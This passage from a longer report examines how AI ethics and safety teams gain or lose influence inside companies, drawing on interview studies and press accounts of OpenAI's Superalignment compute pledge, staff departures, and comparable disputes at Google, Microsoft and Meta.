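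All but two of the 25 researchers also confused harm to society with research ethics, such as protecting the privacy of the people they studied. Several of those who made this mistake worked on responsible AI. Training could correct some of this confusion without changing who has power in the company.

### Keeping quiet

One junior researcher in the same group had worked on a program that swaps faces in images and thought about how people under 18 might misuse it, but said nothing because the manager was excited and the researcher didn't want to be "a buzz killer". Another junior colleague talked about how research could help other teams and left out the harms, at least while settling in. A third participant said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made the rest reluctant to raise possible harms with their managers.

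Ren and colleagues, summarising Ali and colleagues, report that raising an ethical concern becomes a personal liability, particularly for workers from marginalised backgrounds. They also cite Widder and colleagues, who found that companies treat AI ethics duties as low-status "chores" and often give them to women or other underrepresented staff. This finding is among the more direct evidence on status in the interview literature, which mostly concerns power.

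Silence can make a launch look safer than it is, because a manager who hears no objections may reasonably conclude that nobody has found a problem, and will then see even less reason to ask. Many participants told Rakova and colleagues that their coworkers could treat responsible AI as a taboo subject. Some participants had left their organizations by the time the researchers submitted the paper about a year later, though the paper doesn't establish why.

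Testers' success may also be unwelcome. A red teamer at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues about an attack that produced entertaining but invented news of a weather disaster. Leaders at first thought the material might attract visitors to the product through social media. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said they wanted the blue team, the defenders, to win.

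### Turf wars and the final say

The applied scientist's team also reviewed a generative-AI product and wanted it to refuse certain sensitive requests, because people might misuse it. The product team considered the ability to fulfill those requests an exciting feature to sell and would not reduce it. The product team eventually accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system but kept the feature. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude from this and other cases that product teams make the final decision.

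Sometimes product teams skipped negotiation and made decisions about ethics without asking the ethics staff. Some did so because the company was badly organized, others because they resented outsiders telling them what was right on their platform. They believed they knew their systems best. Some of their solutions missed the cause of the problem, and ethics staff had to rebuild them. A disagreement about a safeguard had become a disagreement about who was entitled to judge it, much as the student groups that Bendersky and Hays recorded mixed arguments about rank with arguments about the task.

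Many of the ethics staff did not want decision-making authority. They saw their job as giving product teams a good analysis, and some thought they lacked the background to weigh the trade-offs. The applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still said of the teams' final say that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done." Ahlawat and colleagues think some participants learned to prefer advising because they couldn't make the decisions, though others seemed to endorse the advisory role for its own sake.

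After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from ordinary employees to the board, a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants were highly self-selected and interested in responsible AI. Their case for a veto is strongest when a company can't repair the harm after release, which is seldom true in disputes over product features.

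### How staff get their way

The most effective tactic Ahlawat and colleagues heard about was showing that the law required a change. One participant said a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. A company can't ignore regulators, and a possible fine or scandal turns a speculative harm into a definite one.

Staff also presented ethics as product quality. A language model that invents facts or insults people is a worse product, so fixing it also serves the product team's goals. Some told Rakova and colleagues that they argued it was cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out. One took screenshots of bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

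Ethics teams gained more control than usual during crises, especially around elections or public unrest. The extra authority was temporary, but a tool that one engineer built during such a period to tell different kinds of sensitive content apart led to a wider project. The teams' gain in control fits the prediction that a department gains power when it copes with a new uncertainty, though the engineer's case suggests that a project can continue after that power is gone.

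Teams also worked more quietly, by agreeing on shared targets with product groups or assigning a contact person to each. Some started with the most heavily used models, where one fix would reach many people, and some chose small problems they could solve quickly. Ethics staff also built tools that any team could use, such as classifiers for harmful content and a central service for measuring fairness. Tools spread more easily than new procedures because they needed less help from senior leaders.

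The clearest successes were reviews that began as voluntary and became compulsory. At first the reviewers were "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. During this period they worked out what to ask, and product teams got used to the process. Then, with support from leaders, the reviews became a condition of release, alongside requirements for privacy, security and accessibility.

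In the more developed review processes, a product team prepares a risk assessment and test results, and specific people approve each stage. Some participants said senior leaders read the documents closely and asked whether the team had picked only its best data. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave slower ones for a later version.

Requiring a review before launch gave ethics teams more power in negotiations, as theories of departmental power predict. The applied scientist's three-month deadline shows that this power was limited. Executive support can also disappear. One participant thought a team's work could be "wiped out overnight", and several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews.

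Winning arguments in these ways also narrows the ethics work that gets done, which explains the title *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Software companies often release a minimum viable product, with just enough features to be usable, and Ahlawat and colleagues argue that they treat ethics similarly. A manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to start work that addressed no near-term legal risk and clearly made the product perform worse. One team that had worked on explaining how systems reach their decisions moved to legal compliance, which left less room for other concerns. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main targets.

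Some of these arguments work better than others for catastrophic risk. Product quality is a weak argument where customers don't care about the risk, but a law, or an executive who already takes the danger seriously, could have more influence.

### Where the findings agree and where they differ

In interviews from 2019, 2022 and 2023, people in different samples described the same pressure to launch and the same mismatch between their goals and those of product teams. They also repeatedly described a reliance on goodwill. In a 2026 review, Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness of responsible AI has grown, that the work has become more professional and routine, and that companies use more toolkits and guidelines. Staff still often lack training, organizational support and tools that suit their product.

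The interviews are consistent with this partial progress. Five of the 26 people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* were contractors or volunteers, compared with 11 volunteers among the 26 people Rakova and colleagues had interviewed earlier. The two research teams recruited interviewees differently, so the difference can't be used to measure change in the industry.

Researchers agree less about what would help. Rakova and colleagues draw on research on corporate privacy that found broad, ambiguous rules gave privacy staff more power, because companies needed their judgement. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on other privacy research to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that vague rules let companies decide what counts as compliance and courts may then accept the paperwork as proof. Both could be right at different times, because early ambiguity may strengthen internal experts until the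 company has a routine that satisfies the regulator and needs their judgement less.

The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer definitions of risk so that engineers and sociologists could talk to each other, but many also valued loose definitions for new technology whose harms nobody had listed yet.

### Whose accounts these are

The researchers found participants through their own contacts, company email lists, online groups and recommendations from earlier participants. People with a grievance may be more eager to take part, while those who fear for their jobs may stay away, so it is hard to say which way the samples are biased.

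Several of the researchers also work in the industry. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* has seven authors, four of whom had posts at Google, and the 2026 review has nine, five of whom are at Microsoft Research. Being insiders probably helped them gain interviewees' trust and understand their answers, but it may also have made them more sympathetic to people who do similar work.

The three-month deadline, the missing test interface, the fight over the generative product and the estimate about quick fixes all come from one applied scientist. Other participants described similar pressures, so this person's experience may well be typical, but four vivid examples from one employee are weaker evidence than four from employees at different companies.

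A more serious gap is that the interviews leave out the product teams' side of the argument. Even the ten product and project managers in Ahlawat and colleagues' study worked on AI ethics themselves. When asked how product teams reached their final decisions, participants often admitted that they had little insight. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what it is like to ask for a safeguard and be refused, but much weaker evidence of why product teams refuse, which could be because they are chasing a target or because the recommendation was bad.

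The evidence is also geographically limited. About 80 per cent of the studies in the 2026 review included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

None of the interviewers cited here set out to recruit staff who work on catastrophic risk at frontier labs. Some participants had assessed large language models, and the unnamed companies may include developers of the most capable ones, but the interviews whose dates are known had all ended by August 2023. The problems with timing and access seem most likely to occur at frontier labs too. Fear of speaking up could be weaker in a company whose founders talk about catastrophe themselves, or stronger where confidentiality is stricter. Interviewers could start by asking evaluators when they received a model, whether customers later used the same version, and what changed because of their tests.

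## OpenAI as described by insiders, reporters and court records

OpenAI is the best-documented frontier lab. Academic interviewers usually hide the names of the companies whose staff they talk to, but OpenAI's internal arguments have been reported under its own name. Its chief scientist voted to fire its chief executive, the co-leader of its best-known safety team publicly criticised the company as he left, and scores of their colleagues have talked to reporters, mostly anonymously. The reporting also covers how leaders allocate computer chips, which the academic interviews rarely do.

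OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Models trained on very large datasets then began to work well but became very expensive to build. In 2019 Sam Altman, who became chief executive, set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take large investments from companies like Microsoft, according to Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023). The lab now had investors and needed people who could build products to sell.

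### Tribes and clans

Accounts of OpenAI around 2019 divide its staff into three groups. Exploratory researchers wanted to extend what AI could do and valued the freedom to follow an idea. Safety staff wanted to keep the technology from causing a catastrophe and valued caution. A start-up group wanted to get products into people's hands and valued speed. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Altman called the groups "tribes". Most of what outsiders know about them comes from her reporting.

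Hao uses different terms for OpenAI's internal divisions, though they seem to describe the same ones. She and Charlie Warzel wrote about the divisions in The Atlantic in November 2023, drawing on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The saga at OpenAI*. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025), refers to a "Safety clan". A reader's review on the blog Mal Warwick on Books finds two clans in the book, Safety and Applied, the latter of which turned models into products. The number of groups probably depends on whether one counts researchers who belonged to neither camp.

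The labels make the groups sound more separate than they were. Before they left in 2020, Dario Amodei was vice president of research and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy, so people worried about catastrophe held senior posts in both research and safety. Hao also writes that several projects behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety work. They included work on code generation and on scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how much a model improves with more data and compute. Another was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer.

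Safety staff at OpenAI do not seem to have had low status from the beginning. Colleagues respected their research as useful, adopted their methods and built the company's products on them. But safety staff had little say in how the company used their work, and many of the people most worried about AI felt that Altman had co-opted it for a purpose they opposed.

Many in the Safety clan were also early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort will do the most good. The movement ranks rogue AI among the most serious threats to humanity. According to estimates Hao cites, funding for AI safety research connected with the movement exceeded $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022. Online forums encouraged followers to take jobs at the big labs, especially those that seemed to need watching.

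Safety staff therefore had a source of friends, jobs and esteem outside the company. OpenAI got no money when a foundation paid for safety research elsewhere, whereas the University of Illinois kept a share of its departments' grants. The foundation funding therefore probably made it easier for safety staff to leave without making them much harder to overrule. The movement's reputation collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of its main donors. Many people in the industry then dropped the label, which probably hurt colleagues who were known for it.

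Hao criticizes both camps and thinks they had much in common. Both treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person across most kinds of work, as nearly inevitable, and both wanted people like themselves to control it.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

The group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020, an event Hao calls "The Divorce". *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) gives the usual short explanation, that they were worried about safety, but longer accounts are more complicated.

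According to Hao, the founders had stopped trusting Altman and disagreed with him and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Dario Amodei thought that Altman had not been fully open about the company's deal with Microsoft and habitually told people whatever would win their agreement. This alarmed Amodei because he expected OpenAI to build something that could end in disaster, whereas someone who expected ordinary technology might have accepted the behaviour as normal for a Silicon Valley executive. Hao's book also says the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*.

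A third version gives more weight to the Microsoft contract. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that used more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took at OpenAI. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, summarises the notes. Amodei had argued for a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. Keeping that clause was his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

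These versions are compatible. The dispute seems to have been mostly about who would control a powerful technology and whether that person would keep a promise. None of the versions describes cautious researchers opposing a hasty sales department. Amodei ran research, and Hao says he favoured faster development of AI but slower adoption.

All of these accounts also come largely from the people who left. They include little of Altman's side, partly by his own choice. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to her book and that, shortly before it came out, Altman recommended the two other books about him, in which he had taken part. The claim about the veto is the easiest to test, because a contract either contains such a term or doesn't, while nobody can check Amodei's private judgement that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" that way.

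### The Superalignment team

By 2023 OpenAI had new safety researchers, some from the same growing movement. That July it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company said it had no solution to the problem and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

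Within a year, OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

According to Kahn, OpenAI set a compute budget for each team and reviewed it every quarter. A team that needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, extra graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run models. Kahn reports that Superalignment's leaders asked for it repeatedly and executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn's request for comment.

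The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. One source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most of Kahn's sources said the events of November 2023 made the team's position worse. OpenAI's board fired Altman, and Sutskever voted in favour and delivered the news. Reporters at The Information, a technology news site, learned that employees had been arguing beforehand about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. At a hastily called staff meeting, at least two people asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) write in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* that some employees had seen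 Altman's drive to build the leading business in AI as a betrayal of the company's mission. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that safety practices were not the reason for the board's decision.

Hundreds of employees threatened to resign unless Altman came back, and he was back within days. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, left the board and never returned to work at the company.

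Five of Kahn's sources said that the team had more trouble getting compute after this. They thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough political capital to win arguments about chips. One source disagreed and said that the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be partly right, since the team may have had too little compute from the start and then lost the person best able to ask for more. But if the shortage began in the summer of 2023, when Sutskever was at the height of his influence, then having a powerful sponsor wasn't enough to make OpenAI keep its promise.

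The five sources' account fits Magee and Galinsky's argument that status can turn into power. It also shows that such power is fragile, because a team whose budget depends on one person's standing can lose that budget through that person's actions in the boardroom.

Leike explained his resignation in posts on 17 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would give them other jobs in the company.

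OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and called for rigorous testing, strong security and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn reads this as a shift in emphasis from theorizing about how to make future models safe to testing the models under development.

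Such a shift could leave evaluators better off than alignment researchers, because a launch can depend on an evaluator's tests. The reply doesn't show that OpenAI gave the evaluators the chips it had refused Superalignment.

Other safety staff had different complaints. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure the following week, wrote that technology companies can weaken people who raise concerns by dividing them from each other. Goldman took this to suggest that OpenAI was doing so to its own ethics, safety and governance teams. Krueger also mentioned the many colleagues who were still there, and Goldman counted dozens of employees working on safety. Safety work at the company continued, though without the team that had the largest public promise.

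### What 20 per cent could have meant

The wording of the pledge allowed OpenAI to give safety experiments much less than the fifth of its chips that most readers probably pictured. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the amount, and listed three possibilities: 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent in each year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

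Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. A chip-year is one chip working for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Share in each of the four years | Chips in the first year | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full share every year | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Equal instalments | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 500 | 2,000 |
| Most of it at the end | 2%, 2%, 2%, 14% | 200 | 2,000 |

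Under the most generous reading, the team would get four times as much compute as under either of the other two. In the first year, the only year the team came close to completing, it would get ten times as much under the most generous reading as under the last.

Tech Brew reports that, according to The New Yorker, the team received about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. If that means a share of the compute secured by July 2023, OpenAI broke the pledge on the first two readings but not on the third, under which it could have claimed to be on schedule until it closed the team.

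It is also unclear what the 1 to 2 per cent is a share of. The pledge was based on what OpenAI had secured "to date", and the company went on buying chips. If its stock had doubled from 10,000 chips to 20,000, 1 to 2 per cent of the new total would be 200 to 400 chips, or 2 to 4 per cent of the original stock. For the team to have the 500 chips of the second reading, the stock would have had to grow to between two and a half and five times its original size. Even then, a chip count would overstate the company's contribution, because an old chip does less work than a new one.

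"Secured" is also vague. It could cover only the chips already installed, or also those a supplier had agreed to deliver. "The effort" might mean the Superalignment team or every project at OpenAI with some bearing on the control of advanced models. Under the broader definition, OpenAI could count work by people outside the team. Outsiders did not know how many chips the company had, so they couldn't have checked the calculation even if the wording had been clear.

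Kahn's sources all agreed that the team's compute was far below 20 per cent, and so less than most people would have understood the announcement to promise. But because the pledge was vague, Leike's team could not point to a specific amount that was overdue. It had to apply again each quarter, like everyone else, to executives who had other uses for the chips. OpenAI would have found it harder to neglect a pledge that stated the number and type of chips and a start date, and required quarterly reports.

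### Research against ChatGPT

Some OpenAI researchers later made almost the same complaints about projects unrelated to safety as others had made about Superalignment. The Superalignment story therefore may not prove that OpenAI gave safety research too few resources because it was about safety.

After releasing ChatGPT at the end of 2022, OpenAI hired hundreds of people, many from product, sales and marketing. Earlier employees had mostly come from AI research or the safety community and had joined a company that was more like a laboratory. Goldman suggests that a culture clash between the two groups helped cause some of the company's troubles in 2024. By early 2026 ChatGPT had about 800 million users, and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion because they expected much larger revenues.

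Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers had to ask top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Those working on something other than language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas.

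An allowance that small can be as bad as a refusal, and in one way worse, because a project that gets half the compute it needs may produce a weak result, which then becomes a reason to give it less next time. This may have happened to Superalignment, though none of Kahn's sources said so.

The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected, though their products were well known. A former senior employee "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". The division inside OpenAI thus seems to have been between language models and all other work, with researchers and product staff in both groups.

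The "code red" that Altman declared in December 2025 also put ChatGPT ahead of research, as well as ahead of OpenAI's other products. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's models were getting better at writing code. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT. His memo postponed work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*, a second-hand account. All of these were commercial projects, and advertising, at least, could have brought in money fairly quickly.

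Jerry Tworek's departure in January 2026 is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over resources. Tworek, a vice president of research, had spent seven years at OpenAI and led its work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continuous learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders turned down his requests for compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek said he was leaving to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

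Tworek's high status did not get him the chips. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising, so it would be misleading to call this a victory of product over research. A chief scientist is supposed to make such judgements, but they are easier to make in favour of the technology that already earns the money, and an outsider can't tell how much that influenced Pachocki.

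Two others left for reasons closer to safety and independence. Andrea Vallone led research on model policy, or how a model should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said that she had the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment. The job may have been difficult because the qualities that make a chatbot good company for a lonely person may also bring that person back every day, but this is a guess about her reasons. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested when he left in 2025 that OpenAI was drifting from impartial research to work that promoted the company.

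Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was turning away from research. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" that went beyond any single product.

Chen and his critics may be describing the same budget. Training the next language model is research that takes enormous amounts of compute, and the resulting model ends up in ChatGPT. If Chen counts that training as foundational, research can easily have most of the chips while someone working on a different kind of model has almost none. In his statement, Chen didn't say how much compute went to projects that weren't needed for a product, which is what Tworek and the others were complaining about.

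Former employees mostly blamed competition. One described a "crazy, cut-throat race" in which companies spend so much that they have to concentrate on what they already know how to do. Another thought that OpenAI had less room to slow down than its rivals because the rivals' models were better. Jenny Xiao of Leonis Capital, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company's advantage had moved "from research to user behaviour". If OpenAI's other backers agree, a researcher with an unusual idea will struggle to persuade anyone that the company depends on it.

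OpenAI continued to narrow its work in spring 2026. In March it closed Sora, and it also folded OpenAI for Science, a group that built tools for scientists, into other research teams. On 17 April the heads of both projects, Bill Peebles and Kevin Weil, announced that they were leaving, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026). Peebles wrote that a research lab can thrive in the long term only by "cultivating entropy", apparently a plea to leave room for unplanned work. Weil spoke warmly of his time at OpenAI. He had been chief product officer before he moved to research, so he can't be classed simply as a product person or a researcher. A third executive, Srinivas Narayanan, also announced his departure that day, reportedly to spend more time with his family. The product push is not known to have caused all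 three departures.

Executives refused chips to many groups whose work did not improve the main language models, as the cases of Tworek and the Sora team illustrate, so the refusals to Superalignment don't by themselves show any particular hostility to safety. But OpenAI had made a public promise to the safety team and not to the video team, and it let that promise lapse while the company was becoming much richer. It had announced that safety research for distant risks was more important than an ordinary long-term project, but then treated it as one.

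Altman's views may have contributed. Tech Brew reports that he told The New Yorker his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones. When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This was one flustered remark, and it is hard to reconcile with the dozens of safety staff Goldman counted two years earlier. But it does suggest that the company's spokespeople had stopped using the phrase "existential safety."

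### Who talks, and who doesn't

Employees who are content in their jobs seldom contact reporters, and most of the named critics had left or were leaving. Those who stayed may have seen the same events differently. Some colleagues presumably thought Superalignment's plans were too speculative to deserve a fifth of the company's compute, but hardly any of them appear in the coverage.

Employees with complaints also had reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned, and from acknowledging that the clause existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers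 it says mishandled sensitive information* covers the dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Whatever the merits of OpenAI's case against them, their dismissal won't have encouraged others to talk. The number of people who complain in public is therefore a poor measure of how many are unhappy, and could mislead in either direction.

Several witnesses now work for competitors. Amodei runs Anthropic, which Leike and Vallone later joined, and Sutskever founded his own AI company. Anthropic especially gains from the belief that OpenAI is careless, because it has presented itself as the lab that puts safety first. Amodei took his notes while he was still at OpenAI, and Leike posted his criticism before he joined Anthropic. This makes their accounts a little more credible, since neither can have invented his complaint to suit a new employer, although Amodei was already in a dispute with Altman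 when he wrote some of his notes.

The memos appear to build a case against Altman, so they may leave out evidence in his favour. The one Sutskever compiled opens with a list of alleged patterns of behaviour, the first of which is "Lying". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz, who call the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reported contents also concern Altman's honesty much more than the distribution of staff and chips, so they are of limited use for judging how safety teams fared.

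Several sources on OpenAI repeat the same few investigations, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups published in 2025, consists largely of material the press had already reported. The Hans India's article draws heavily on the Financial Times, and Tech Brew and Semafor both summarise The New Yorker.

Hao is one of the few journalists who have had access to OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. For her book, however, executives kept her out of the building, so she relied on people willing to talk without the company's help. This again favours people with complaints.

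Some claims are much better supported than others because they don't depend on anyone's memory. The text of the 20 per cent pledge, Leike's posts, and the reply from Altman and Brockman are all public, and Altman admitted that the clause about shares existed.

The claim that Superalignment received far less than 20 per cent has good support from six anonymous sources, Leike's more general statement under his own name, and The New Yorker's later figure, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. The exact figure of 1 to 2 per cent is less well supported. Several of the Financial Times's sources said it was difficult to get compute for work outside language models. Tworek's public remark suggests the same, but Chen denied it.

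Sworn evidence has so far done little to settle these points, because the people who described the refusals did so in press interviews. Jury selection in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *Sam Altman* collection. Musk's main grievance, that OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission, concerns the whole company, and California's later complaint about OpenAI's culture is still an allegation. The quarterly compute budgets and the list of refused flex requests would be better evidence than either side's account of Altman's character.

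The evidence is weakest on motive. Kahn's sources thought the team lost out because it had lost Sutskever, and Leike thought products had come first. Executives may also have judged the team's proposals a poor use of scarce chips, as Pachocki reportedly did with Tworek's. McGrew and Murati would know, but neither has explained it publicly in any of this reporting.

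## Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic compared

OpenAI's safety researchers may have lost arguments because colleagues didn't respect them enough, or because any company competing with rivals would have overruled them. OpenAI's history alone isn't enough to tell which. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have faced much the same competition but gave safety work different standing. This section compares who had prestige at each company, who controlled the resources, and what happened when aims conflicted.

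The cases are not fully comparable because the best-documented disputes at Google, Microsoft and Meta involve responsible-AI teams, while Anthropic's safety teams work mostly on catastrophic risks. Some of the differences between the companies may come from the kind of work the teams do rather than its status.

### Google: famous researchers and a blocked paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was already well known for *Gender Shades* (2018), which she wrote with Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT. They tested commercial software that classified people in photographs as men or women, and found that it made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Gebru's team was in the same research division as Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models.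 She had as much academic prestige as many of the people building those models.

Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which warned that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from web text and write fluently enough to mislead people. Google was already using language models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including being told who had objected, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

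Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper left out relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said it had arrived for internal review a day before the deadline, but reviewers needed two weeks. Some Google researchers said publicly that nobody had ever held their papers to that standard. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had made some staff question their place at Google. In February 2021 the company dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

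Gebru's reputation turned her departure into international news but gave her no authority over what Google published. Magee and Galinsky would expect this of someone with status but little power. Besides the paper, the dispute involved an angry email Gebru had just sent colleagues about how Google treated women and minority staff. A manager cited the email as a reason to end her employment at once.

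In May 2021, Google announced plans to double its AI ethics research staff to about 200, under a senior engineer, Marian Croak. The team had just lost both its leaders, so headcount alone was a poor measure of the state of responsible AI at Google that year.

ChatGPT's success put the rest of Google's researchers under pressure. In April 2023 the company merged Brain with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, partly because they didn't think one company should control such a powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that their talks with Google had failed. After the merger their lab was responsible for Gemini, Google's main commercial model, and its researchers' work was tied much more closely to product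 schedules.

Pichai presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems more safely. A year later, Google moved its responsible-AI research teams into Google DeepMind to put them near the people training the models. A 2026 plan to move about 90 AI responsibility staff to global affairs would again separate safety work from model training.

In April 2025 seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its rules on publishing research. They said that generative AI papers it considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo, and that authors needed approval from more colleagues. Some said the company had held back a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its new policies allowed its teams to keep publishing.

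The 2025 rules applied to some of the most admired model-builders in the industry. That makes them harder to explain as a sign that Google didn't value ethics research, which was a possible reading of the blocked paper in 2020.

### Microsoft: a central office without its design team

Microsoft had divided its responsible AI work between two groups. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and Ethics and Society helped product designers apply them. It is unclear how colleagues regarded either group, but the evidence about why Ethics and Society shrank is unusually good.

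According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the change, at which John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressure was still there. In March 2023 Microsoft closed what remained of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

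Accounts of motive at other companies mostly come from former employees guessing at their managers' reasons, whereas Montgomery was a manager giving his reason to the people affected. He cited haste and didn't criticise the team's work, and most of the people who left the team in October moved to other jobs at Microsoft.

Before the closure, the team had written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team feared that people would use the tool to imitate living artists, reducing their income, and suggested blocking artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product with the public without adopting this suggestion. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo.

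The company also said it had been adding responsible-AI staff for six years, in product teams as well as in the central office. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, who led that office, counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. If those figures are right, losing the last seven members of one team made little difference to the total. The loss may have mattered more to designers, because a central office can tell a product team what the rules require but have nobody free to help it work out a design.

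### Meta: a fight over rank with safety on the sidelines

Meta's Responsible AI team started in 2019. According to Business Insider, it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could implement anything. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the team. Most members went to the group building generative-AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the team's members would continue to support that work across the company.

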